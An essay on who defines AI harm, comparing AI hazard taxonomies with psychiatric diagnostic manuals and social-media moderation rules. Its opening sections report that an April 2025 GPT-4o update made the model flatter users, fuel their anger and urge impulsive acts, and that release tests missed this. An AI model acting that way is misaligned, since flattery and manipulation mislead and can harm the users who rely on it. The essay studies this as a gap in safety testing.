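# Who Decides What Counts as AI Harm: The Making and Politics of Hazard Taxonomies

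## What a hazard taxonomy is and what it is used for

A hazard taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of danger an AI system may present, with a definition of each and rules for doubtful cases. Companies use these lists to decide what to test before they release a model, engineers use them to train filters, and governments have begun to attach legal duties to them. Many of the lists have only one or two dozen categories, so somebody has to choose what to include.

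An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows how much can depend on one entry in a taxonomy. The update made GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to set against the good results, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

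OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the danger for some time. But sycophancy was not among the problems that could stop a launch. The tests that could stop one dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident invention), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. After the withdrawal, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems stop a launch. A sycophancy category might not have changed the outcome, since the company would still have had to set a failing score and act on it, but it would at least have provided a measurement of what made the testers uneasy.

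### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, words that people often use interchangeably. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people are, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

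Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, adapted these ideas to AI for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They widened the definition of harm to include disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human, labour and intellectual property rights, and they count harm to mental health as harm to health. They call an event in which an AI system leads to such harm an AI incident. They define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is itself a hazard. ISO/IEC would call the near miss a hazardous event and reserve "hazard" for its source.

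Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose in one of every thousand answers. That tendency is the hazard, and a poisoned patient is the harm. Out of 100,000 answers, about 100 will be wrong. In a hospital where pharmacists check each dose, perhaps two of those errors reach a patient. In a public app with no check, perhaps 50 do. The hazard is the same in both places, but the risk is 25 times higher in the app. Anyone who reads a hazard test as a measure of risk will approve both uses or forbid both. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an industry safety benchmark, warns against that reading, saying that its taxonomy sorts hazardous content and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

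Other lists use these terms more loosely. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that counts inadequate fail-safes as a harm, although a missing fail-safe causes no injury until something else goes wrong. They suspect that companies like to talk about risks because it lets them avoid answering for damage already done, but they offer no direct evidence of that motive. Their own usage differs from ISO/IEC's too, since they place harm in the past and risk in the future. The choice of word also affects legislation. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu note in *The terminology of AI regulation* that the European Union's AI Act sets its safety requirements by risk, while Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act classified systems by the harm they could cause.

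### The parts of a taxonomy

A hazard category such as "defamation" is usable only with a definition. Under the standard that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a response fails for defamation if it is both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Exclusions narrow the category, which does not cover fictional characters or anyone dead for at least 25 years. A threshold sets how far a response can go before it fails. For instance, general, widely available information about a crime passes, but a response that assembles available facts into a plan of action fails. When a response fits two categories, annotators, the people who label the examples, need only decide whether it fails under any category. They treat ambiguous material as benign by default.

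Small choices of wording can greatly change what a category measures. The same standard has a category for specialised advice, including health advice, that measures only whether the advice carries a disclaimer. Annotators pass advice that has one and fail advice that doesn't, without checking whether it is accurate. A wrong drug dose therefore passes under this category if it comes with a disclaimer. The rule is partly sensible, because any careful reader can spot a disclaimer but few can check a dose.

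### From definition to decision

Once a category is written, annotators are the first to use it. They have to apply the written policy whatever their own views, because developers treat their labels as the correct answers when training other models.

Many of those other models are guard models, which read users' prompts or a chatbot's answers and label them safe or unsafe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the instructions for one of them, Llama Guard. The instructions list 14 numbered categories, the sixth of which is specialised advice, and developers can rewrite the category descriptions to suit a product. According to NVIDIA, Llama Guard 4 bases its labels on the taxonomy of MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the AILuminate benchmark, plus a category for abuse of tools that run code.

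People who use the same names for hazard categories may still disagree about which cases belong in them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that safety policies were inconsistent across public datasets and guard models, more so for users' prompts than for models' responses. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the published rules of real platforms and found that their performance varied widely between categories. On social media content, their average recall was 0.479, so they missed more than half of what the rules treat as unsafe. A chatbot's operator may therefore include a category in its policy but use a filter that rarely enforces it.

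Benchmarks also use the category. Their makers commission prompts designed to provoke a violation, collect the model's responses and turn the share of failures into a grade. Ghosh and colleagues judge the responses with a panel of models, some of them open evaluator models trained further for the task. They keep the panel's membership secret so that developers cannot install it as a filter and earn a perfect score. The same definition can therefore shape both a chatbot's filter and the evaluator that grades the chatbot, so a harm the definition omits can get past both.

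Taxonomies also inform decisions. A company may let a bad test result block a release or may only record it, as OpenAI did with deception tests before May 2025. In law, a definition can settle which events count as serious. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a "serious AI incident" with the one then proposed for the EU's AI Act. It includes a death, serious harm to health, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A wrong dose meets this definition if it kills a patient, but probably not if it causes a bad night. They add that each jurisdiction may judge seriousness differently.

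### Content, capabilities and incidents

The lists discussed so far are mostly content taxonomies, which sort a model's outputs. A capability framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, lists dangerous abilities a model could have, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and states the safeguards the company will require once a model has them. A classification of incidents sorts events that have harmed someone, or might have.

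*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework for classifying AI incidents, developed at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It is based on a year of annotating about 100 cases from the public AI Incident Database. A case counts as AI harm only if a clear chain of events links the system's behaviour to the harm, and the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour. The framework separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering, because observers agree more readily about tangible harm. It also separates "harm events", in which damage definitely occurred, from "harm issues", in which it reasonably could have. One case may need several entries. For example, the Dutch tax authority's fraud model wrongly accused thousands of families,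 and the debts that followed were tangible harm, but the model also disproportionately singled out immigrant families, which needs a separate entry.

The number of AI incidents depends on how harm is defined, even when counting events that have already happened. Hoffmann and Frase observe that two public databases both show a steep rise in incidents but differ substantially in their totals, probably because the people who run them define harm and collect incidents differently. The OECD's definition would widen the gap because it includes harm that an AI system leads to only indirectly.

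GPT-4o's flattery would have been hard to place on any of these lists. Much of it was neither hateful nor criminal, and flattery is a far less dangerous ability than weapons design. An incident database could have recorded it, but only after someone was harmed or nearly harmed.

### What a score leaves out

A safety score depends on which violations the taxonomy lists, because the score is the share of answers without a listed violation. In a hypothetical test with four categories and 250 prompts in each, a model with 20 violating answers out of 1,000 scores 98%.

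Suppose this model also flatters users in 50 of its answers without breaking any listed rule. The annotators correctly mark those answers as acceptable, and the score is 98%. If the next version flatters users in 500 answers, the score is still 98%, because the formula doesn't include the number of flattering answers. If that version also commits only 10 listed violations, its score rises to 99%, and a buyer who compares the two scores will pick the version that flatters users ten times as often.

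Now the testers add a fifth category, flattery, with 250 prompts, and the new version fails 200 of them. It now has 210 violations in 1,250 answers, and its score drops to 83.2%, although the model has not changed. If the testers had instead added 250 prompts from a category that the model never fails, the score would have risen to 99.2%. A safety score can therefore change because the model changed or because the list of categories did, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same list.

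ISO/IEC make the same point about products in general. In their guide, "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, though people take it to mean protected from all hazards. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word where it adds no information. A longer list of hazards is not always better. Each new category needs prompts, money and a definition that different annotators will apply in the same way, and flattery is harder to define than a recipe for a bomb. Adding vague categories would broaden what a score covers but make it less informative.

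### How classifications hide the choices behind them

The standard account of how such lists acquire authority is Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which studies classifications of diseases, nurses' work and race under apartheid. They write that an ideal classification follows consistent principles, has categories that never overlap, and covers everything in its field. No working system they examined met all three conditions. People therefore have to decide what to merge and what to leave out, and Bowker and Star write that "each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and dangerous, but not bad.

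A committee argues over a category, the result goes into a form and then into an information system, and later users see only a box to fill in, not the argument behind it. Bowker and Star give the example of a statistical committee that had to define the beginning of life by counting attempted breaths and weighing the infant. This made the records more exact but did not settle the moral question. They borrow a phrase for this, "the substitution of precision for validity".

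Being on a list also has drawbacks. Hospital records used to leave out much of what nurses do, and one nurse complained that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". Researchers at the University of Iowa drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions to make the work visible. But the list could also make it easier for managers to watch nurses and to hand parts of their job to cheaper staff.

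Guard models fit this account rather well. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose makers adopted an existing taxonomy of 28 categories because a new one "could introduce its own biases". If Bowker and Star are right, the borrowed list carries over the choices of the people who first wrote it and makes those choices harder to see, although operators can extend or narrow the categories. The report on another guard model, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), is unusually frank in acknowledging that the taxonomy "encodes one deployment policy" and that categories such as politics and religion are normative rather than technical. Yet it presents 14 categories and withholds another, which accounts for 2,948 rows of training data.

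CSET's framework has an "Other" category for harms that fit nowhere else, so that someone can review them later and notice patterns. A filter with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" has no such category, and it marks as safe any harm its makers did not anticipate.

Publishing everything would not fully solve this, because a form is usable only if it leaves some choices unstated. Bowker and Star mention a 1927 manual on joint causes of death whose terms allowed 34 million combinations. Complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each.

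### Participation, procedure and results

If choices are unavoidable, it matters who makes them and how. Legitimacy here means a rule's standing with the people it affects. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019), a paper about the European Union, sets out three ways political scientists judge it. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens participate and whether those in charge respond to them. Throughput legitimacy depends on procedure, which Schmidt and Wood judge by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Output legitimacy depends on results. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for limited participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both.

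For a hazard taxonomy, the practical questions are whether the people exposed to the hazards helped write the list, whether an outsider can find out why a category was included or left out and hold someone to account for it, and whether the list reduces harm. A good benchmark grade doesn't show any of these things. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects to treating audits, benchmarks and risk scores as evidence that a system is acceptable, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

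Participation can also give people less influence than it appears to. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings formed part of the training signal for the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI thinks they probably pushed the model towards flattery. But the ratings recorded which answers people liked, and gave users no say in what the company should test for.

Wider participation and fuller procedure take time, which is the most practical argument for letting companies write their own lists. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) examines the governance of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It covers participation and procedure but not results. The protocol's developers work in the open, which helps transparency, but outsiders have few ways to hold the project's leaders accountable for design decisions. According to the paper, a project that follows traditional, formal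 standard-setting may also lose out to faster efforts led by industry.

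## How medicine decides what counts as a disorder

Psychiatrists have published official lists of mental disorders since the 1950s and have left good records of their arguments about what belongs on them. Medicine now has two main lists. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which covers only mental disorders. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, or ICD, which covers all of medicine. Countries use the ICD to count illnesses and causes of death.

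The American Psychiatric Association, a professional society, controls the DSM. Its trustees periodically appoint a task force to prepare a new edition (Oquendo et al., 2026, *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*). Specialist work groups review the evidence on existing diagnoses and propose changes. For DSM-5, published in 2013, the association also invited public comments on a website. The ICD, by contrast, needs final approval from governments. WHO staff and outside experts draft it, and delegates of the member states adopt it at the World Health Assembly. The two lists are connected. DSM-II, for example, used ICD code numbers, and where American psychiatrists did not use an ICD term, it printed that term in brackets after their own.

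Insurers need diagnostic codes to process claims, and public health officials need to know how common each condition is, so psychiatrists often cannot leave a hard case undecided. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) contrasts this with astronomy, where a disputed category usually has fewer consequences. A diagnosis can also have legal force. As late as 1989, the US government barred homosexual people from entering the country on the grounds of "mental illness", according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019).

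### How homosexuality left the DSM

The first DSM, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". DSM-II, in 1968, reclassified it as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, attributes these entries largely to psychoanalysts, who based their theories on patients who had come for treatment. Meanwhile, researchers outside psychiatry had studied people who were not patients. Alfred Kinsey found in his surveys that homosexuality was more common than psychiatrists believed. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of psychological test results from 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, in which she found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. American psychiatrists mostly ignored her result for more than a decade.

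Gay activists brought this research to the association's attention. They disrupted its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the association responded by giving them places on panels. In 1971 Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the federal government had fired for being gay, and the activist Barbara Gittings told psychiatrists about the stigma the diagnosis caused. They returned in 1972 with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who wore a rubber mask and spoke as "Dr. H. Anonymous" because he feared for his career. Drescher considers activism the most important cause of the change that followed.

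Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist on the American Psychiatric Association's task force on nomenclature, wrote the proposal in June 1973. He looked for what the other disorders in the manual had in common and concluded, in the association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), that a disorder must regularly cause distress or come with some general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexual people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not meet this definition. Some psychiatrists held that a failure to function heterosexually was itself an impairment. Spitzer replied that if falling short of an ideal were enough, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism, racism and male chauvinism.

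Accounts of the next step conflict. Drescher writes that the Nomenclature Committee accepted Spitzer's reasoning and that other bodies then reviewed and approved it. Zachar and Kendler write that Spitzer bypassed the committee because he expected it to reject the proposal, and sought support from three other committees instead. The association's document does not settle which account is right. It lists approvals by the Reference Committee, the Assembly and the trustees, but describes the rationale as the Nomenclature Committee's position paper.

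The trustees voted in December 1973, with 13 in favour, two abstaining and four absent, as Time's *The Sexes* reported the following year. They replaced the entry with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were troubled by their attraction to their own sex or wished to change it.

Opponents led by the New York psychiatrist Charles Socarides then used a petition to force a vote of the whole membership. Schmeck (1974), in *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals*, reported on 9 April 1974 that 5,854 members had voted for the trustees' decision and 3,810 against, with 367 abstaining. The trustees won 58% of the ballots returned, or 61% excluding abstentions. Opponents later said that only a quarter of eligible members had voted. But Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, put the number of eligible voters at 17,910,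 which would make turnout about 56%.

The losing side had a better complaint about a campaign letter. All three candidates for the association's presidency and two of its vice-presidents had signed the letter, which urged members to uphold the decision. Nothing in the letter showed that the National Gay Task Force had conceived it and raised $3,000 to print and post it. Socarides called the letter deceptive and asked for a new vote. Judd Marmor, who had signed it and had since won the presidency, said that it reflected the signers' own views but conceded that it would have been "more correct" for the task force to identify itself.

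### What the vote settled

Critics of psychiatry have since cited the referendum as proof that psychiatric diagnoses are a matter of opinion. Drescher objects that members voted on whether to support the trustees' decision, not on whether homosexuality was an illness, and that defenders of the diagnosis had demanded the vote. He describes the ballot correctly, but the distinction is rather weak, since a vote against the trustees was a vote to restore the diagnosis.

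The vote did not mean that most psychiatrists had changed their minds. Four years later, a medical journal sent questionnaires to 10,000 members of the association and tallied the first 2,500 replies. Time's *Sexes* reported that 69% of these respondents considered homosexuality "usually a pathological adaptation" and 18% disagreed. Early respondents may not be typical, but the margin is large. Zachar and Kendler suggest that the removal could succeed anyway because Spitzer had offered a definition of disorder that psychiatrists could accept while still disagreeing about whether homosexuality was desirable. He was careful to say that the change did not declare homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality.

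The decision combined a factual claim with a choice of values. Hooker's finding was factual, and another researcher could have repeated the test and got a different result. The rule that a disorder must involve distress or impairment was a choice of values, which no experiment could have established. The finding counted against the diagnosis only once psychiatrists had adopted that rule. But they were not free to adopt just any rule. Spitzer's rule, the one they chose, fitted almost everything else in the manual, whereas the rival rule would have counted vegetarianism as a disorder.

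His rule had a weakness too, because it ignored where the distress came from. A gay man distressed by the threat of losing his job still qualified for a diagnosis, and Drescher notes that the new category legitimized therapies meant to change people's orientation. DSM-III replaced the category with "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in 1980. Critics asked whether short people unhappy about their height were also mentally ill, and the association dropped the diagnosis in 1987. WHO removed homosexuality from the ICD in 1990.

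Zachar and Kendler think homosexuality should never have been on the list of disorders, but they still defend deciding by vote. When the evidence does not settle a question and a profession cannot wait, they argue, informed experts should decide by a procedure their colleagues see as fair. Choosing those experts is difficult. Opponents of the removal complained that nobody on the Nomenclature Committee specialised in homosexuality, but many specialists had a stake in keeping the diagnosis because their field depended on it.

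### Moving a diagnosis instead of deleting it

WHO faced a similar problem with transgender people, except that many of them want medical treatment. ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental disorders. Deleting the entry would have reduced the stigma, but it could also have removed the code that clinics use to justify and bill for hormones or surgery. ICD-11 replaced it with "gender incongruence", in a chapter on conditions related to sexual health. The diagnosis requires a marked and persistent mismatch between the gender a person experiences and the sex assigned at birth, but not distress. DSM-5's related diagnosis, gender dysphoria, requires distress or impairment, much as Spitzer's rule would.

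The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 in May 2019, and it took effect in January 2022, although each country chooses when to switch its records. The American Psychiatric Association could not have moved a condition to another chapter, as WHO did, because its manual covers only mental disorders.

### Whether two clinicians agree

A category is of little use if two clinicians who examine the same patient reach different conclusions. Since DSM-III the association has tested this in field trials, which usually express the result as a statistic called kappa. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading, because two clinicians who diagnosed at random would still agree about many patients. Kappa corrects for this:

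kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. By chance, they would both say yes to about 9 patients and both say no to about 49, so chance agreement is 58%. If they agree about 70 patients, they share only 15 of their 30 depression diagnoses, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29.

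DSM-III gave each disorder an explicit list of criteria, largely to improve agreement between clinicians on diagnoses. The abstract of *DSM-III field trials* (1979) describes agreement under the two earlier manuals as usually only fair or poor. In the first phase of the new trials, with 281 adult patients, the overall kappa for the main psychiatric disorders was 0.78 when two clinicians took part in the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. Separate interviews are a harder test because a patient may say different things on different days.

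For DSM-5 the association ran a stricter trial at 11 academic centres. Researchers assigned each patient at random to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient separately, in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports usable results for 23 diagnoses. It rates the clinicians' agreement as very good for five, good for nine, questionable for six and unacceptable for three. The table gives some of these results, with the range where more than one centre tested the disorder.

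| Disorder | Kappa | Range across centres | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | Good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | Good |
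| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One centre | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 | Unacceptable |

The result for depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, almost exactly matches the worked example. If clinicians diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder as often as in that example, its kappa of 0.67 would mean that they agreed on about 23 of the 30 patients. The trial report attributes the low figure for depression partly to patients who have several conditions at once. One clinician may record depression, anxiety and alcohol use as separate disorders, while another explains all the symptoms as effects of trauma. Agreement also varied widely between centres. For borderline personality disorder, it was very good in Toronto and questionable in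 Houston, although both used the same definition.

Researchers also disagreed about how to rate kappa values. An older standard treats any kappa below 0.4 as poor. In January 2012, before the results came out, members of the DSM-5 team proposed calling values from 0.2 to 0.4 "acceptable", arguing that diagnoses elsewhere in medicine often do no better. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that researchers in one of the team's own comparison studies had described a similar level of agreement as poor, and cited the 0.66 from the DSM-III trials as proof that clinicians could do better. The reply to their letter argued that the old figures were probably inflated. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials had chosen which patients to include. Only three diagnoses had 25 or more cases, and four disorders scored a perfect 1.00 on three or fewer cases each.

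The criticism of the old trials is convincing, but 0.28 is still not a good result. By the time the team published its findings, it was calling that range "questionable". A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, gave a more optimistic estimate that about two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would receive a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit. It added that the trials had not tested whether clinicians do better when they follow a patient over time.

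Reliability did not decide what went into the manual. The association dropped mixed anxiety-depressive disorder but kept major depression with its criteria largely unchanged. It also added disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children with severe and persistent irritability, despite a kappa of only 0.25. Even high reliability cannot show that a category is a disorder. In 1970 two psychiatrists could probably have agreed almost perfectly on which of their patients were homosexual, but their high kappa would not have shown whether those patients were ill.

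### Who pays the experts

Drug companies have an interest in how a disorder is defined, because a wider definition can mean more customers. For DSM-5, the association required panel members to disclose their financial ties. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that this policy had not reduced those ties. An editorial in the same journal, *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), reports that nearly 70% of the DSM-5 task force had ties to drug companies, up from 57% for DSM-IV. The figure was 83% for the panel on psychotic disorders and 100% for the panel on sleep disorders.

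Disclosure depends on members reporting their own ties. For DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of the text, researchers could check Open Payments, a federal database in which companies must report what they pay doctors. It covered the 92 panel and task force members who were physicians based in the United States. Of these, 55 (60%) had received payments, according to *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*.

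These studies count financial ties but do not identify any criterion that a panel would have written differently without the money. The same review reports more direct evidence from drug trials, where the odds of a favourable result were about 3.6 times higher when the lead researcher had a financial tie to industry. This is still a correlation, which could arise if companies prefer to work with researchers who study promising drugs. Even so, Cosgrove and Krimsky have good reason to say that transparency alone is not enough. The editorial goes further and cites social science research suggesting that disclosure can make bias worse.

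Outside review would be another safeguard. In January 2012 a coalition of psychologists asked the American Psychiatric Association to submit the most controversial DSM-5 proposals to independent scrutiny. The association's president, John Oldham, refused, saying that no outside organisation could match the range of expertise it had assembled, according to Dx Revision Watch's *American Psychiatric Association rejects call for independent review of DSM-5 proposals* (2012). He may well have been right, but his refusal left the association to judge its own work.

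The written rules for clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a condition, are stricter. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts of interest should make up only a minority of a guideline panel and should not chair it. The DSM-5 task force would not have met the first recommendation, and many guideline panels probably don't either. Across 37 studies with 14,764 guideline authors, 45% had at least one conflict, and the share ranged from 6% to 100% across studies. In the ten studies that looked for undisclosed payments, 32% of authors had received some.

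### Plans for the next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of its diagnostic manual, the DSM. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposed four-part assessment covering a patient's circumstances and daily functioning, biological factors, the diagnosis, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The committee also proposed replacing "Statistical" in the manual's title with "Scientific". By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) was treating the new name as settled.

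WBHM (2026), an Alabama public radio station, reported that the next edition of the DSM will be a "living document" online, with no strict timetable. The American Psychiatric Association is asking for the views of both health professionals and people with psychiatric conditions. In the 1970s, activists had to disrupt two of its annual meetings to be heard in this way. An invitation to comment still gives people much less influence than a vote would.

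The American Psychiatric Association took from 1973 to 1987 to fully remove homosexuality as a diagnosis from the DSM. An online manual would be easier to correct, so a similar change might take less time. But frequent changes would be hard to test. Even with 11 centres, the DSM-5 trials had too few patients to give a precise result for eight of the diagnoses they were meant to cover.

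## How online platforms wrote their rules on harmful content

Facebook, YouTube and other online platforms revise their rules on what users may post far more often than psychiatrists revise the DSM, and they need no outside approval. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what users post and also lets them remove material they find offensive. Platforms removed content mainly for commercial reasons, because users who came across abuse or gore spent less time on the site and saw fewer advertisements.

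### From one page to a rulebook

In 2008 Facebook's moderators worked from a one-page list of banned material, such as nudity and pictures of Hitler. Dave Willner, who joined the team that year, later told ProPublica that the list ended with the instruction "Take down anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". In 2006 YouTube's ten reviewers had also worked from one page of bullet points, which lawyers and policy staff expanded into a six-page booklet within months.

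Gut feeling worked as a standard while most moderators were young American graduates reviewing posts by American students. It stopped working when Facebook began to hire moderators abroad. One group in India received a list of features that made a picture too sexual, and a general instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two they were deleting pictures of open-mouthed kissing, which Facebook allowed.

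Willner replaced the page with a rulebook of about 15,000 words. He reasoned that forty moderators told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist, so he wrote rules about things they could see on the screen. His manager, Jud Hoffman, borrowed John Stuart Mill's principle that power may be used against people only to prevent harm to others. For threats of violence, the team turned this into a checklist of four details (time, place, method and target) and treated a threat as credible if it gave any three. Moderators had to delete a threat to stab a named woman at a party, for example, because it gave a method, a target and a place. Hoffman told ProPublica that the team later found physical harm too narrow a test and looked at how countries with free expression handle other kinds of harm.

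Few people wrote these rules. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, describes the policy staff of the big platforms as a few hundred "largely white, largely young, tech-savvy Californians" who moved between the same companies and knew one another. Many senior staff were lawyers steeped in American ideas about free speech. Nicole Wong, who ran content policy at YouTube's owner, Google, saw nothing offensive in videos mocking the king of Thailand until she visited the country and met people who wept over them. Google then blocked most of the videos for viewers in Thailand only.

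Outsiders could change a rule or its enforcement if they had enough influence. Gillespie reports that fourteen countries had laws against Holocaust denial, but Facebook blocked it only in the four that had pressed the company about it. Facebook used to delete a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who interviewed many of the people who built these systems, told ProPublica that moderators had probably removed it thousands of times. The company relented in 2016, after Norway's leading newspaper printed an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on its front page.

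### How a standard becomes an instruction

Leaked training slides that ProPublica published in 2017 show how Facebook turned a general ban on hate speech into steps that a moderator could follow in seconds. The moderator first checked whether a post contained an attack, such as a slur, a curse or a call for violence, and then identified the target. Facebook protected groups defined by race, sex, gender identity, religion, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, or serious disability or disease. If a post described its target by two traits, the group was protected only if both were on the list. Otherwise Facebook called the group a "subset" and allowed most attacks on it.

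| Target of the attack | Traits | Moderator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Race and sex, both protected | Delete |
| Black children | Race, protected; age, not protected | Leave up |
| Female drivers | Sex, protected; driving, not protected | Leave up |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion, protected; radicalisation, not protected | Leave up |

One slide asked trainees which of the first three groups Facebook protected, and the correct answer was white men. The rule also explains two decisions that otherwise look inconsistent. Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, but it deleted a Black activist's post calling all white people racist and suspended the activist's account for a week.

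Facebook's rules unintentionally left Black children unprotected. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that subsets such as female drivers had not seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy, defended the rules as a way to apply one standard to people who disagree about what is acceptable, but conceded that the outcomes were not always perfect. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that treating all races and sexes identically protects "the people who least need it".

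Bickert's defence has some merit. Moderators in Manila and Dublin can apply the two-trait test and get the same answer, which they could not do with an instruction to "delete racist speech". But as with psychiatric diagnoses, agreement does not show that the category is a good one. The test led moderators to agree on a result about Black children that few people would have chosen.

Facebook amended the rule as problems appeared. When large numbers of Syrian refugees reached Europe, it made migrants a "quasi-protected" group. Users could not call for violence against migrants or dehumanise them, but could demand their exclusion. Moderators had to allow a post that called migrants "filthy" but delete one that called them "filth". Facebook later began to protect age when an attack combined it with another protected trait, such as race, so the rule then covered Black children.

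### A shared list of terrorist content

Terrorist propaganda moves between platforms, so the large companies built a shared database to find copies of it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded in 2017, runs the database. It holds hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of files, instead of the files themselves. For a picture, software typically converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size and calculates a 256-bit fingerprint. Similar pictures have similar fingerprints, so a slightly altered copy still matches. A company that finds a match decides under its own rules whether to remove the post.

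To share hashes, the companies needed a definition of terrorism that they could all accept, and governments have never agreed on one. The companies used the United Nations Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List. A company could share the hash of a picture or video only if it had removed the file as terrorist content and someone on the list had produced it. The governments on the Security Council, rather than the companies, therefore decided who was a terrorist.

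In practice the UN list covered al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups. In a review of the database, GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that the database excluded the manifestos of the far-right attackers who killed people in Norway in 2011 and in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019. They were excluded because none of the attackers was on the UN list and because the database did not accept PDFs, the usual format for manifestos. The omission mattered because such texts can inspire further attacks, and the El Paso attacker cited the Christchurch manifesto.

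By July 2021 the database covered about 320,000 pictures and videos, 93% of them from entities on the UN list. That percentage alone doesn't prove bias, since Islamic State produced a great deal of propaganda. The missing manifestos are better evidence of bias. A human rights assessment commissioned by GIFCT found a widespread view among the people it worked with that the database focused disproportionately on Islamist rather than white supremacist content. GNET (2021), GIFCT's research network, published an explanation of how this could happen even if the UN list were fair. The UN lists a group only if its acts are grave enough to bring international sanctions, so the list may include only some of the world's terrorists.

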